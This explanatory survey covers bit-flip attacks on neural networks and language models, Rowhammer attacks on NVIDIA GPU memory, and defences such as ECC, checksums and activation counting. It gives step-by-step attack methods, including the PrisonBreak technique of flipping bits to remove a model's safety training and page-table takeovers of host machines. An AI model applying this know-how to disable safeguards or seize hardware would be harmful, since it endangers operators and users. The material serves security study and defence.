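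### What one flip does to a number

A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its digits. If the exponent field holds e, the digits are multiplied by 2^(e − 15). The weight 0.5 equals 1 × 2^−1, so its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the field's top bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated flips of this kind on a real GPU. Many language models use *bfloat16*, another 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, as many as the 32-bit format described earlier. The same flip in *bfloat16* makes the weight far larger than it does here.

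An 8-bit integer weight is a whole number of fixed-size steps, from −128 to 127, with no exponent. Flipping its top bit changes the weight by 128 steps, the largest change one flip can make. If each step is 1/128, this flip changes a weight of 0.5 (64 steps) to −0.5 (−64 steps).

Hong and colleagues measured the damage from single bit flips in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. In the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time. In the larger ones, they tested only exponent bits, and in some cases only a sample of the weights. In almost every network, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit that, when flipped alone, made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. All 19 networks had at least one weight where a single flip could cause a loss of more than 90%.

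In the five networks where the researchers compared directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did this much damage. Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes them enormous. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only shrink a weight that was already small. The proportion of vulnerable weights is close to half because these networks replace negative values with zero, which usually wipes out the effect of a huge negative weight. When the researchers let negative values through in one network, 99% of its weights became vulnerable.

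Storing the weights of a small digit classifier in 8 bits or fewer reduced the vulnerable share from 50% to 1–2%. This supports the hypothesis that integer formats prevent the most catastrophic flips, at least in the weights themselves. But Rakin, He and Fan's 13 flips broke a network that had 8-bit integer weights.

### Searching for the worst bits

Their method, *progressive bit search*, uses the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training uses the gradient to lower the loss, and the attacker uses it to raise the loss. *RA-BNN* (2021) describes a search within each layer followed by a comparison between layers:

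1. On a private copy of the model, the attacker runs a small batch of inputs and calculates the gradient for every bit of every weight.
2. In each layer, the attacker flips the bit that should raise the loss most, measures the actual loss and restores the bit.
3. The attacker compares the layers and keeps the flip that did the most damage.
4. The attacker recalculates the gradients and repeats the process until the model is no better than guessing.

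Suppose the gradient for the weight 0.5 is −0.3, so raising the weight slightly lowers the loss by 0.3 times the increase. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 1, so the predicted rise in the loss is (−0.3) × (−1) = 0.3. This prediction is rough because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the attacker measures the loss after a trial flip.

The method assumes that the attacker can flip any bit. *DeepHammer* (2020) adds a list of the memory cells the attacker can flip and the direction each one flips. If no available cell matches a bit, the search moves on to the next candidate.

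### Rewiring a sparse network

To save space, a chip running a sparse network may store only the nonzero weights and their positions. *SparseBFA* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2022) attacks such networks by flipping bits in the positions rather than in the weight values.

Suppose a layer has 16 inputs and a nonzero weight belongs to input 5, which is 0101 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 1101, or 13, so the weight now applies to input 13 instead of input 5. A check for unusually large weights would miss this, because the weights' values haven't changed.

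Gradients are less useful here because a position can't change by a small amount, so the attacker has to try the flips. In the layer of 4,096 by 16,384 weights described earlier, each position takes 12 + 14 = 26 bits. If 5% of the weights were nonzero, trying every flip would mean running the network about 87 million times. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore tried only the positions of weights that seemed important, based on the kinds of estimates developers use to decide which weights to prune.

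The search reduced a sparse ResNet-50's accuracy from 60% to below 1% with an average of 3.2 bit flips. Just one flip was enough for a network with a simpler ten-class task. The first and last layers were the most fragile, and excluding them raised the averages to 11.8 and 12.8 flips. The attack also worked on the object detector described earlier. Random flips in the positions did little harm, as with ordinary weights.

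Sparser networks were easier to break. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute this to the larger number of wrong positions to choose from. Another possible reason is that a heavily pruned network has fewer spare connections to make up for a lost one.

### One bit among billions

Language models are hundreds of times larger than these classifiers. That could have protected them, because they take far longer to search and might have more redundancy. The published version of *AttentionBreaker* points out that recalculating gradients after every flip takes too much time and memory for models this large. The original 2024 version instead used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines the most damaging sets of flips and discards the rest. Three flips in an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from 67.3% to zero. Guessing would score about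 25%, so the model had stopped giving usable answers.

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) needed only one flip to break a network. It ranks weights by multiplying the size of each weight's gradient by the largest change a flip could make without taking the weight outside its layer's normal range. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, this rules out changing 0.5 to 32,768 but allows changing it to −0.5. The search skips any weight whose gradient is too small to reach the top 100. For Qwen3-14B, this left 15,569 weights to score out of 14.8 billion. The attacker then tries the 100 best flips one by one. The whole search took 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

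With bfloat16 weights, a single flip could reduce each of the seven models to below chance on both MMLU and a test of classifying film reviews. Between 7 and 62 of the 100 candidates in each test could do this alone. The 8-bit versions were harder to break if the attacker could flip only the integer weights. Usually just one or two candidates worked, and in 3 of 14 tests none did. However, an 8-bit model keeps some of its numbers in 16 bits, and when the attacker could flip those too, one flip was always enough. Each result is the best of three runs on 100 questions. The flips were simulated, so the experiment measures how fragile the models are but doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the chosen bit.

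A model that scores zero is easy to notice. According to *SilentStriker* (2025), the three-flip attack raised Llama 3 8B's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 12.6 to about 470,000, so its output was gibberish. Xu, Peng and colleagues designed SilentStriker to make a model's answers wrong but still fluent, so an operator might take much longer to notice the attack.

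Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, flipped bits to remove a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They first searched for flips that made the model begin its answer with "Sure", but some of the resulting models repeated the word endlessly, and others agreed and then refused. They then used complete harmful answers, written by uncensored models, as the target, and chose the flips that did the least damage to the model's other abilities. They had to choose the flips one after another, because two flips that each helped alone could work against each other. For a model with 7 billion weights, their shortcuts cut the search from an estimated 177 days on one GPU to about nine.

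The attack worked on ten open models, and those with weaker safety training needed fewer bit flips. These flips affect every user, while a prompt that gets past a model's safety training affects only that conversation.

| Attack | Model | Number format | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AttentionBreaker* | Llama 3 8B | 8-bit integer | 3 | MMLU score falls from 67.3% to 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | bfloat16 | 1 | MMLU score falls from 68% to 0% |
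| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 8-bit integers only | 1 | MMLU score falls from 79% to 8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 8-bit integers only | 5 | MMLU score falls from 64% to 4% |
| Coalson and colleagues | Ten open models | 16-bit floating point | 5–25 | Attack succeeds on 80–98% of harmful requests |

### Answers that never end

Bit flips can also waste a service's computing time. *BitHydra* (2025) uses them to stop a model from ending its answers. In Llama 3 8B, a single flip made every test answer run to the limit of 2,048 tokens, up from an average of 260, so answers took nearly eight times as many decode steps on average. Unlike the sponge examples described earlier, this attack lengthens the answers to ordinary prompts. The ten models tested included two trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Because reasoning models produce long outputs anyway, an operator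 might take longer to notice the change and would probably have set a higher limit.

The *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) causes endless answers by flipping bits in the routers of mixture-of-experts models. A router that scores 64 experts using 2,048 activations per token has only 131,072 weights. A random flip in a model with billions of weights will almost never hit one of them, but an attacker who can choose the bit can target them directly. If a flip makes one of these weights enormous, the score of one expert depends almost entirely on a single activation. The router then picks that expert only for tokens where the activation has the same sign as the weight, and for all of them. Many tokens therefore go to the wrong experts, even though the experts' own weights are intact.

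### Why a few weights matter so much

An experiment in *Rotated Robustness* (2026) helps explain how language models can be both tolerant of bit flips and fragile. In each of 500 trials, it randomly flipped 0.03% of the weight bits, or about 200,000, in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model. The model's perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst case. Further tests found bits that could cause such a collapse when flipped alone.

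The model failed in 26 of 500 trials. If a single critical bit caused each collapse, roughly 180 of the model's 680 million weight bits would be critical, and one random flip would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting one. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for these bits directly.

Guo and colleagues found that the critical bits cluster. In Llama 3.1 8B, many were in the second block's *down-projection*, the matrix that shrinks the feed-forward network's expanded values back to their original number. Its output is added to the running set of numbers that all later blocks use, so an error this early passes through almost the whole model. Protecting this matrix alone would not be enough, because the researchers still found 18 critical flips when they excluded it from the search, mostly in the first block's down-projection.

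### The wide numbers in a quantised model

Some of the most damaging bits in a quantised model are outside its quantised weights. A chip that multiplies 8-bit integers adds the products in a 32-bit register, because the sum would overflow a smaller one. It therefore usually stores the bias, the constant added to each sum, in 32 bits too. Flipping a high bit of a bias can change it by more than a billion steps, compared with at most 128 for a weight, though each bias step is smaller. Quantised language models also keep their *normalisation weights*, which rescale a token's activations between layers, as floating-point numbers. Developers don't reduce these numbers to fewer bits because they take up little space and rounding them would reduce accuracy.

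In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026), one random flip in a wide number lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 75 percentage points in the median trial, while one in an 8-bit weight had no effect. The paper's attack, CoarseHammer, flips whichever bits it can reach in the wide numbers. In simulations where it could reach all of them, up to 64 flips reduced four language models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, compared with at most 12.5% when the same number of flips was spread over the whole model. Storing the weights of Llama 3.2 3B in about six or four bits instead of eight gave no protection. The attack succeeded in 96% of runs because the normalisation weights stayed the same.

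CoarseHammer can only make a model useless. Removing safety training or producing fluent wrong answers requires precise changes, which an attacker has to search for. CoarseHammer also requires the wide numbers to be in DRAM. If a chip kept them in its own memory, Rowhammer could not change them, though lasers or voltage glitches perhaps could.

Newer *block-scaled* formats add another kind of influential number. In one common design, each group of 32 four-bit weights shares an 8-bit scale, which is a power of two. The scale takes up 8 of the group's 136 bits, or about 6%, and every weight in the group depends on it.

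Suppose the scale is 2^−8, or 1/256. The format adds 127 to the exponent and stores the result, 119, which is 01110111 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the right, which is worth 8, changes the stored value to 127 and the scale to 2^0 = 1, so all 32 weights become 256 times as large. The largest value a four-bit floating-point weight can store is 6, so a weight can grow from 6/256, or about 0.02, to 6. Flipping a bit in one of the four-bit weights instead would change only that weight, by at most 12/256, or about 0.05.

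Flipping bit 2 would change the weights by a factor of 16, and flipping bit 4 by a factor of 65,536. The direction of the change matters as much as its size. In this example bit 4 is 1, so flipping it would shrink the 32 weights almost to zero, effectively pruning them, which networks often tolerate. Flipping the top bit, which is 0, would multiply the weights by 2^128. The results would probably overflow, and the operator would notice quickly.

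These calculations show how far the weights move, but not how often the model fails as a result. The 67-million-weight layer contains about 2.1 million such groups, many of which may matter little. Some direct evidence comes from an experiment on other quantised formats, cited by Abumandour and colleagues. Gongye and Fei flipped single bits in quantised models on an FPGA accelerator and found that a layer's scale could be a single point of failure. A random flip is also more likely to hit a scale than a bias or a normalisation weight, because scales take up much more of the model.

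### Does the attacker have to know the weights?

Progressive bit search and its successors require a white-box attacker, meaning one who knows the model's architecture and weights. Anyone can get these if the service runs a public model, but the attacker still has to know which number format the service uses and where it keeps the weights in memory.

Companies often fine-tune public models, which changes the weights, but many of the same bits remain critical. Hong and colleagues tested image classifiers that reused the first ten layers of a public network and retrained the rest. Every vulnerable weight in the reused layers remained vulnerable, as did more than half of those in the retrained ones. Coalson and colleagues found that their flips also worked on other language models with the same architecture and initial training. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack on language models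 that relies on this overlap. The attacker ranks the weights of a public model with the victim's architecture to choose which bits to flip in the victim. Vision-language models often contain a public language model, so *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) warns that the risk spreads from one to the other.

An attacker using CoarseHammer needs to know only the network's architecture, which is much easier to learn through side channels than its weights. The attack worked even while the network was still being trained. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six image classifiers for 50 rounds and flipped up to four bits at the start of each round. Four of the classifiers dropped to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet-50 held up best because training partly repaired the damage between attacks, but it still dropped to chance in 44% of runs.

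Keeping the weights secret therefore does little to stop an attacker who only wants to break a model. It helps more against attacks that change a model's behaviour in a particular way, unless the model is closely related to a public one.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest way to limit the damage is to record the normal range of each layer's weights and reject any value outside it. This catches the change from 0.5 to 32,768 but misses all of Guo and colleagues' flips, which stay within the range by design.

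Another option is to limit the activations, so that one corrupted weight can't overwhelm the other values. Hong and colleagues reduced the share of vulnerable weights in AlexNet from 47% to 3% by replacing the function after each layer with one that never outputs more than 6. Abumandour and colleagues tested a similar defence, Ranger, against CoarseHammer, and it made no difference. An 8-bit network already limits its activations to nearly the same range. A corrupted bias pushes an output channel to the limit for every input, and clipping keeps it there. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 90% to 67%, but the other five networks still failed in nearly every run.

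Developers can also train networks to withstand flips. Single-bit weights can only be +1 or −1, which limits the damage an attacker can do with each flip. According to Abumandour and colleagues, progressive bit search needed 541 flips to break a small classifier with such weights, compared with 28 without them. But single-bit weights often reduce accuracy, and the network still contains biases and other multi-bit numbers, because reducing those to one bit would do too much harm.

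Aegis, another defence, adds extra outputs partway through a network and answers each request from a randomly chosen one, so damage to a late layer affects only some answers. Progressive bit search needed up to 38 times as many flips against Aegis. CoarseHammer needed a median of six flips instead of four, because most of its targets in ResNet-18 were in early layers that feed nearly all the outputs. When the researchers trained the extra outputs to withstand CoarseHammer's flips, 99% of attack runs still succeeded, with a median of ten flips.

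Retraining a large language model to resist bit flips could be extremely expensive, but *Rotated Robustness* proposes a defence that needs no training. In general, a rotation multiplies a layer's input x by a matrix R and its weights W by the transpose of R. The output is unchanged, since (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx, but a very large activation is now spread over many positions, so no single weight is multiplied by all of it. Flipping one of the most critical bits should therefore do less damage. An attacker who knew the rotation could search the rotated model for new critical bits.

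### Detecting the flips

A *checksum* is a short number calculated from a block of data, which almost always changes if the data do. The operator calculates checksums when loading the model, then recalculates them later and compares the two sets. A 32-bit checksum for every 4,096 bytes would increase memory use by 0.1%. At the speed of the TPU v5e described earlier, reading 8 billion one-byte weights takes about 10 milliseconds. If the chip could calculate checksums as fast as it reads, a full check every ten seconds would take 0.1% of its time. An attacker could then corrupt at most about ten seconds of answers before the operator reloaded the model. *BitFlipScope* (2025) studies how to locate and repair the corrupted part of a language model.

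Unlike range limits, checksums can detect a change of any size, but many published schemes save time by checking only part of the model. Abumandour and colleagues describe RADAR, which protects the top bits of 8-bit weights, and HASHTAG, which checks only the layers a gradient search would choose. An attacker who flips bits in a bias avoids both. A checksum that just adds up the weights can also miss an attack, because raising one weight by 128 steps and lowering another by 128 leaves the sum unchanged. A *cryptographic hash* prevents this but takes more computation.

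Even a perfect check of every weight, bias and scale would not cover the program that runs the model. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes attacks on shared mathematical libraries, in which flipping one bit of a library's code can disrupt every network that uses it without changing any weights.

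## Can an attacker flip those bits on real hardware?

A program with no special privileges can flip bits in the memory of several NVIDIA workstation cards. In 2025, the first such attack flipped eight bits in about five days. By August 2026, a later attack was flipping about one bit per second on the most vulnerable card. On another card, it took over the host computer with error correction turned on.

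### From the memory cell to Rowhammer

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, called a cell. Cells form rows, and rows form banks. On the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, a row holds 2 kilobytes and a bank has about 64,000 rows. To read even one byte, the memory has to *activate* the whole row, which copies it into a buffer that all the rows in the bank share. Reading another row in the same bank requires closing the first and activating the second.

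Charge leaks out of the cells, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. But each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak faster. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row so often before its neighbour's next refresh that a weak cell in the neighbour can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The attacker never reads or writes the damaged row, so access permissions on that row don't prevent the attack.

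In some cells, a full charge stands for 0 instead of 1, so bits can flip either way. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) found that 347 of 379 flips on an A6000 went from 0 to 1, the direction that can make a floating-point weight enormous.

Rowhammer has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. A flip took about 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, but only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers responded with *target row refresh*, a circuit in the memory chip that detects rows with many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers learned to overload it by activating many decoy rows as well.

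*DeepHammer* (2020) applied Rowhammer to neural networks in ordinary computer memory. The attack moved the pages that held a model's weights onto cells known to flip, and within minutes lowered the accuracy of 8-bit networks to that of random guessing. However, the models ran on a CPU, and a GPU has its own memory, which the attack did not target.

### Why GPUs seemed safe

GPU memory presented several obstacles to flipping bits. An attacker has to activate different rows of one bank, but NVIDIA keeps the map from addresses to banks and rows secret. Each access takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with 60 on a CPU. The A6000 refreshes every row within 23 milliseconds, compared with 32 to 64 for CPU memory. Nobody outside the industry knew what defences the memory chips contained.

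Lin and colleagues overcame all of these problems in GPUHammer, the attack mentioned earlier. They worked out the map by timing pairs of accesses. If two addresses are in different rows of the same bank, the memory has to close one row before opening the other, so the pair takes measurably longer.

The speed problem was harder. A single thread takes 300 nanoseconds per activation, so it can make about 77,000 in 23 milliseconds. The A6000's defence tracks 16 rows per bank, so the attacker had to use at least 17. Each row would then get only about 4,500 activations, but the weakest cell the researchers found needed 12,300 to flip.

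The attack made up for the slow memory by running many GPU threads in parallel. The A6000 refreshes a few rows at a time, about every 1.4 microseconds, and the threads together activated 24 rows once each in every interval between refreshes. There are about 16,400 intervals in 23 milliseconds, so each of these rows received about 16,400 activations, just enough to flip the weakest cells.

### Eight flips

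GPUHammer spent 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found eight cells that flipped. It then tested four of the flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. In its scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, and the attacker frees memory containing one of these cells just before the victim loads a model into it.

Two of the four flips were harmless because they changed only a weight's low-order digits. The other two hit the top bit of the exponent. Each 16-bit weight starts at an even address, so a weak cell always holds the same bit of whichever weight is there, and the attacker didn't have to choose the weight. The researchers moved the model to a random new position up to 50 times. The classifiers' original accuracies were between 57% and 80%, and in the best attempt a single flip reduced each to about 0.1%. On average, eight attempts were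 enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy.

NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The A6000's ECC repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of memory, and each of the eight flips was the only one in its block. But ECC uses about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes of memory (6%). In tests by Lin and colleagues, it also reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Many cards run with ECC off for these reasons.

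### From one flip to the whole computer

The earlier evidence was eight flips on one card. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and found flips on 16 of them, with an average of about 1,000 per gigabyte, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. They obtained more flips by activating the rows on both sides of the target near the end of each refresh interval, when the defence was no longer monitoring activations.

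Even at 1,000 flips per gigabyte, only about one bit in 8 million can flip. An attacker who needs to flip one particular bit of a model would have to be lucky or able to move the model around in memory. Three attacks published in 2026 avoid this problem by flipping a bit in a *page table* instead.

Page tables keep programs apart. They translate the addresses that a program uses into locations in physical memory, and each entry points to one block, called a page. NVIDIA's GPUs store these tables in the same memory as the users' data. The attacks work roughly like this:

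1. The attacker finds a weak cell and gets the GPU's driver to place one of the attacker's own page tables on top of it.
2. The attacker flips the bit, so that an entry points to a different page. If the entry pointed to page 1,000, for instance, flipping the bit worth 16 makes it point to page 1,016.
3. The attacker has arranged for another of their own page tables to be in that page. Their program can now edit this table as if it were ordinary data, and so give itself access to any page in the GPU's memory.
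4. Each entry also records whether its page is in the GPU's memory or the host computer's. Changing this can open up the host's memory too.

In GDDRHammer, the flip changes an entry in the last level of the page tables. Only about 9% of the flips Hu and colleagues found were suitable, because the bit has to be in the right part of an entry and far enough from the rows the attacker activates. Once they had a suitable flip, their program took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to all of the host's memory.

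In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues targeted the level above, the page directory, whose entries point to whole page tables. The bit flip redirects an entry to a fake page table that the attacker has written. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), they also caused 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, so the problem is not limited to workstation cards.

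Both attacks reach the host only if its *IOMMU*, a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access, is off. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, reached the host with the IOMMU on. The GPU must still be able to write messages into a few buffers that the driver reads. The driver trusted these messages, so the researchers could forge one with a false length and make the driver overwrite its own memory. That gave them a root shell, with full control of the host. They found similar mistakes in dozens of places in the driver. NVIDIA can fix these software bugs, unlike the weakness in the memory cells.

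For a model's owner, losing control of the GPU's page tables is worse than any attack on individual weights. The probes described earlier needed millions of measurements to recover a few weights, whereas Lin and colleagues could read a language model's weights directly from memory. An attacker with this access can also overwrite any weight. Searching for the most damaging bit still helps, but that bit no longer has to be in a weak cell.

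An attacker can also degrade a model without changing its weights, as with the attacks on shared libraries mentioned earlier. In another experiment, GPUBreach altered one instruction of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, in the GPU's memory. The accuracy of the same five classifiers fell to about 0.1%, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

All three attacks assumed that ECC was off. This was realistic, since Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out workstation GPUs with ECC off by default. Still, NVIDIA's advice to turn ECC on appeared to work for anyone who followed it.

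### How three errors fool error correction

ECC relies on flips being rare enough that two seldom fall in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) found so many flips that this was no longer true.

Earlier attacks mostly activated the decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage. Simply repeating the useful activations doesn't help, because a GPU normally merges repeated requests for the same row. But the researchers found that it doesn't merge requests that come from different groups of threads and go to different parts of the row. They also found that the memory's defence intervened only about once every 72 refresh intervals, rather than every interval, as they had thought. They could therefore activate the damaging rows 6.6 times per interval on average, or about 108,000 times between refreshes of the same row, compared with GPUHammer's 16,400.

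With ECC off, they tested four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks of 16 bytes with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 73,000 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 378,000 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

The number of double flips is about what we would expect if the flips were randomly located. Four banks of the A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks of 16 bytes. If n flips fall on M blocks at random, about n²/2M pairs share a block. GPUThor's 57,247 flips on the A6000 should therefore produce about 49 pairs, close to the 53 in the table. For GPUHammer's eight flips, the expected number of pairs is about one in a million. The expected number grows with the square of the number of flips, so 7,000 times as many flips should produce about 50 million times as many pairs.

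The A6000's ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, as far as the researchers could infer from its behaviour. NVIDIA has not published the error-correcting code, but it belongs to a family that corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Such codes allow only certain patterns of bits, and any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits.

The simplest example stores a single bit four times, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. Suppose the memory holds 0000:

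- **One flip** gives 0001. This is one step from 0000 and three from 1111, so the decoder restores 0000.
- **Two flips** give 0011, which is equally far from both. The decoder knows that something is wrong but can't tell which pattern is right, so it reports an error.
- **Three flips** give 0111, which is only one step from 1111. The decoder concludes that one bit has flipped, "corrects" it to 1111 and reports a successful repair.

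The GPU's code uses far fewer extra bits, but three flips can fool it in the same way. (Strictly, one extra byte can guarantee the detection of every double error for at most 120 bits of data, and 16 bytes is 128 bits. If the researchers' inference is right, the code must miss some double errors too.)

They then turned on ECC on the A6000 and attacked it again. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip. As in the example, the ECC treated the triple flip as a single error and flipped a fourth bit. The program kept running with the wrong data, and this one error was enough for them to take over the host, even with the IOMMU on.

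Detected errors are dangerous too. The card stops all its programs after detecting an error, but this takes about 10 milliseconds. During that time, a program can still use the corrupted page table, and the attack took less than 1 millisecond to gain control of a host whose IOMMU was off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for the attack.

An attacker who only wants to cause an outage has an easier task. The A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one forces a reset. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as one study of data-centre GPUs found, the card is out of service for about 23% of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for warranty replacement.

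ECC also helps the attacker find weak cells. A program takes about 3 milliseconds longer if the card corrects an error during the run, so the attacker can tell when a bit has flipped even though the data look intact. Administrators can also watch for these corrections, but the card's count of them becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives full control of the host on all four cards with ECC on. The experiment showed this only for the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider did not let customers turn on ECC. The attack would probably be easier on the A5000, which had far more double and triple flips.

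Turning on ECC still makes an attack much harder. With ECC off, an attacker took over a host through an A6000 in 1.1 minutes, including the search for a weak cell. With ECC on, finding suitable cells took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. Staying unnoticed for four days is hard on a shared card but easier on a workstation where the attacker already has an account.

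NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which coordinates computing for researchers, warns that updating the GPU driver does not fully solve the problem.

### Which GPUs are vulnerable?

The confirmed cases all involve GDDR6 memory on cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020.

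| GPUs | Memory or generation | Attacks tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6, Ampere | GPUHammer and GPUThor on all four; GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach on the A6000 | Flips on all four models |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6, Ampere | GeForge | Flips |
| RTX 3080 (laptop), A10 | Ampere | GPUThor; GPUHammer on the RTX 3080 | No flips |
| RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40, RTX 4090 | Ada, the generation after Ampere | GPUThor; GDDRHammer on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards | No flips |
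| A30, A100 | HBM2 and HBM2e, Ampere | GPUThor on the A30, GPUHammer on the A100 | No flips |
| H100, B100, RTX 5090 | HBM3 and GDDR7 | None | Unknown |

Data-centre GPUs for large language models use HBM, so none of these experiments shows that an attacker could flip bits on the hardware behind a major chatbot. The lack of flips on the A100 is only weak evidence of safety, though, because the result depends so much on the method. GPUHammer, the only attack tried on the A100, found 23 flips on an A4000 on which GPUThor found more than 18,000.

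Rowhammer can in principle flip bits in HBM too. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests, using special equipment instead of a GPU, in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after about 20,000 activations. GPUThor's activation rate on GDDR6 is more than five times that figure, but bits in HBM take longer to flip if the memory's built-in defence detects the access pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that the cards without flips may have a different version of target row refresh, which would require a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable at all.

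HBM3 and GDDR7 chips also contain their own ECC, which hides single flips from the rest of the system and makes weak cells harder to find. Researchers have still managed to flip bits in DDR5 computer memory with the same kind of protection. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder for an attacker to crash other customers' work. If anyone found a way to cause a triple flip that the ECC handled as a single flip, the error would still go unnoticed.

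Whether an attack is possible also depends on how the provider divides the GPU. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's scheme for splitting a data-centre GPU into isolated parts gives each customer separate memory channels. One customer's data are therefore never in the same bank as another's, which rules out direct attacks on a neighbour's weights. Lin and colleagues list as unknown whether this also stops attackers from corrupting their own page tables.

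### Counting activations

A stronger code could correct more errors but would use more memory and bandwidth, and the existing one already has enough overhead that many operators turn it off. It is better to prevent the flips. Target row refresh fails because it tracks only a few rows, and two newer defences count row activations more systematically.

*Refresh management* counts the activations in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, the memory controller has to pause and give the DRAM chip time for extra refreshes. The count covers the whole bank, so the chip still has to work out which rows' neighbours are at risk. *Per-row activation counting* instead keeps a counter for every row. If a row reaches its limit, the chip signals the controller to pause, then refreshes that row's neighbours. Decoys no longer help the attacker, because they can't stop the chip from tracking other rows.

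In Hu and colleagues' experiments, which used a row on each side of the target, a flip took at least 8,500 activations. A limit of 4,000 per row before a refresh would keep the two rows' total to 8,000, below that threshold. The limit has to fall as memory becomes denser and flips need fewer activations, and a lower limit more often interrupts ordinary programs that use some rows heavily.

The standards for GDDR6, HBM3 and DDR5 already include refresh management, but Hu and colleagues cite studies in which no CPU with DDR5 memory used it. Some cards with GDDR6X, a faster variant of GDDR6, seem to use it, and Lin and colleagues suggest this may be why they found no flips there. Per-row counting is newer and is part of the DDR5 standard. Nobody has yet measured the overhead of either on a GPU, where thousands of threads compete for memory. Both need hardware support, so they can't fix the cards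 that people already own.

The driver could protect the page tables by keeping them far from any memory row that a user's program can activate, or by choosing their location at random. Hardware could also attach a cryptographic code to each entry and refuse to use an entry whose code doesn't match, however many bits have flipped. These measures would stop the takeovers described above but would leave the weights exposed.

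### Glitches in the clock, voltage or electromagnetic field

Rowhammer changes stored data, whereas the clock and voltage glitches described earlier make a circuit pass on a wrong value because it has too little time to finish. The Edge TPU runs at 500 MHz, which gives a circuit 2 nanoseconds for each step. If a multiplication normally takes 1.7 nanoseconds, a voltage drop that slows the logic by 25% stretches it to about 2.1, and the chip stores the result before it is ready. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil can disturb one area of the chip without affecting the rest.

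Most glitches last for a few cycles and corrupt one calculation, which a neural network may well tolerate. The attacker has to time them carefully, or corrupt a weight as it is loaded into on-chip memory, so that every later calculation that uses the stored copy is also wrong. Like the probes described earlier, physical glitches mainly threaten devices that an attacker can take home.

Shared FPGAs are an exception, because one customer can build a circuit that pulls down the voltage for everyone on the chip. *DeepStrike* (2021) combines such a circuit with the kind of voltage sensor described earlier, a chain of logic gates. The sensor shows which layer of the victim's network is running, so the attacker can lower the voltage at a vulnerable moment and make the network misclassify its input.

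*Deep-Dup* (2021) uses the same kind of power-hungry circuit to disrupt the transfer of weights from off-chip memory. The accelerator misses one packet of weights and uses the previous packet twice. The attacker can choose which packets to duplicate by trying different combinations and watching how the victim's answers change. This requires no knowledge of the weights, whereas most of the bit-flip searches in the previous section needed a copy of the model. A provider can reduce the risk on a shared FPGA by refusing to load circuits that look designed to waste power.

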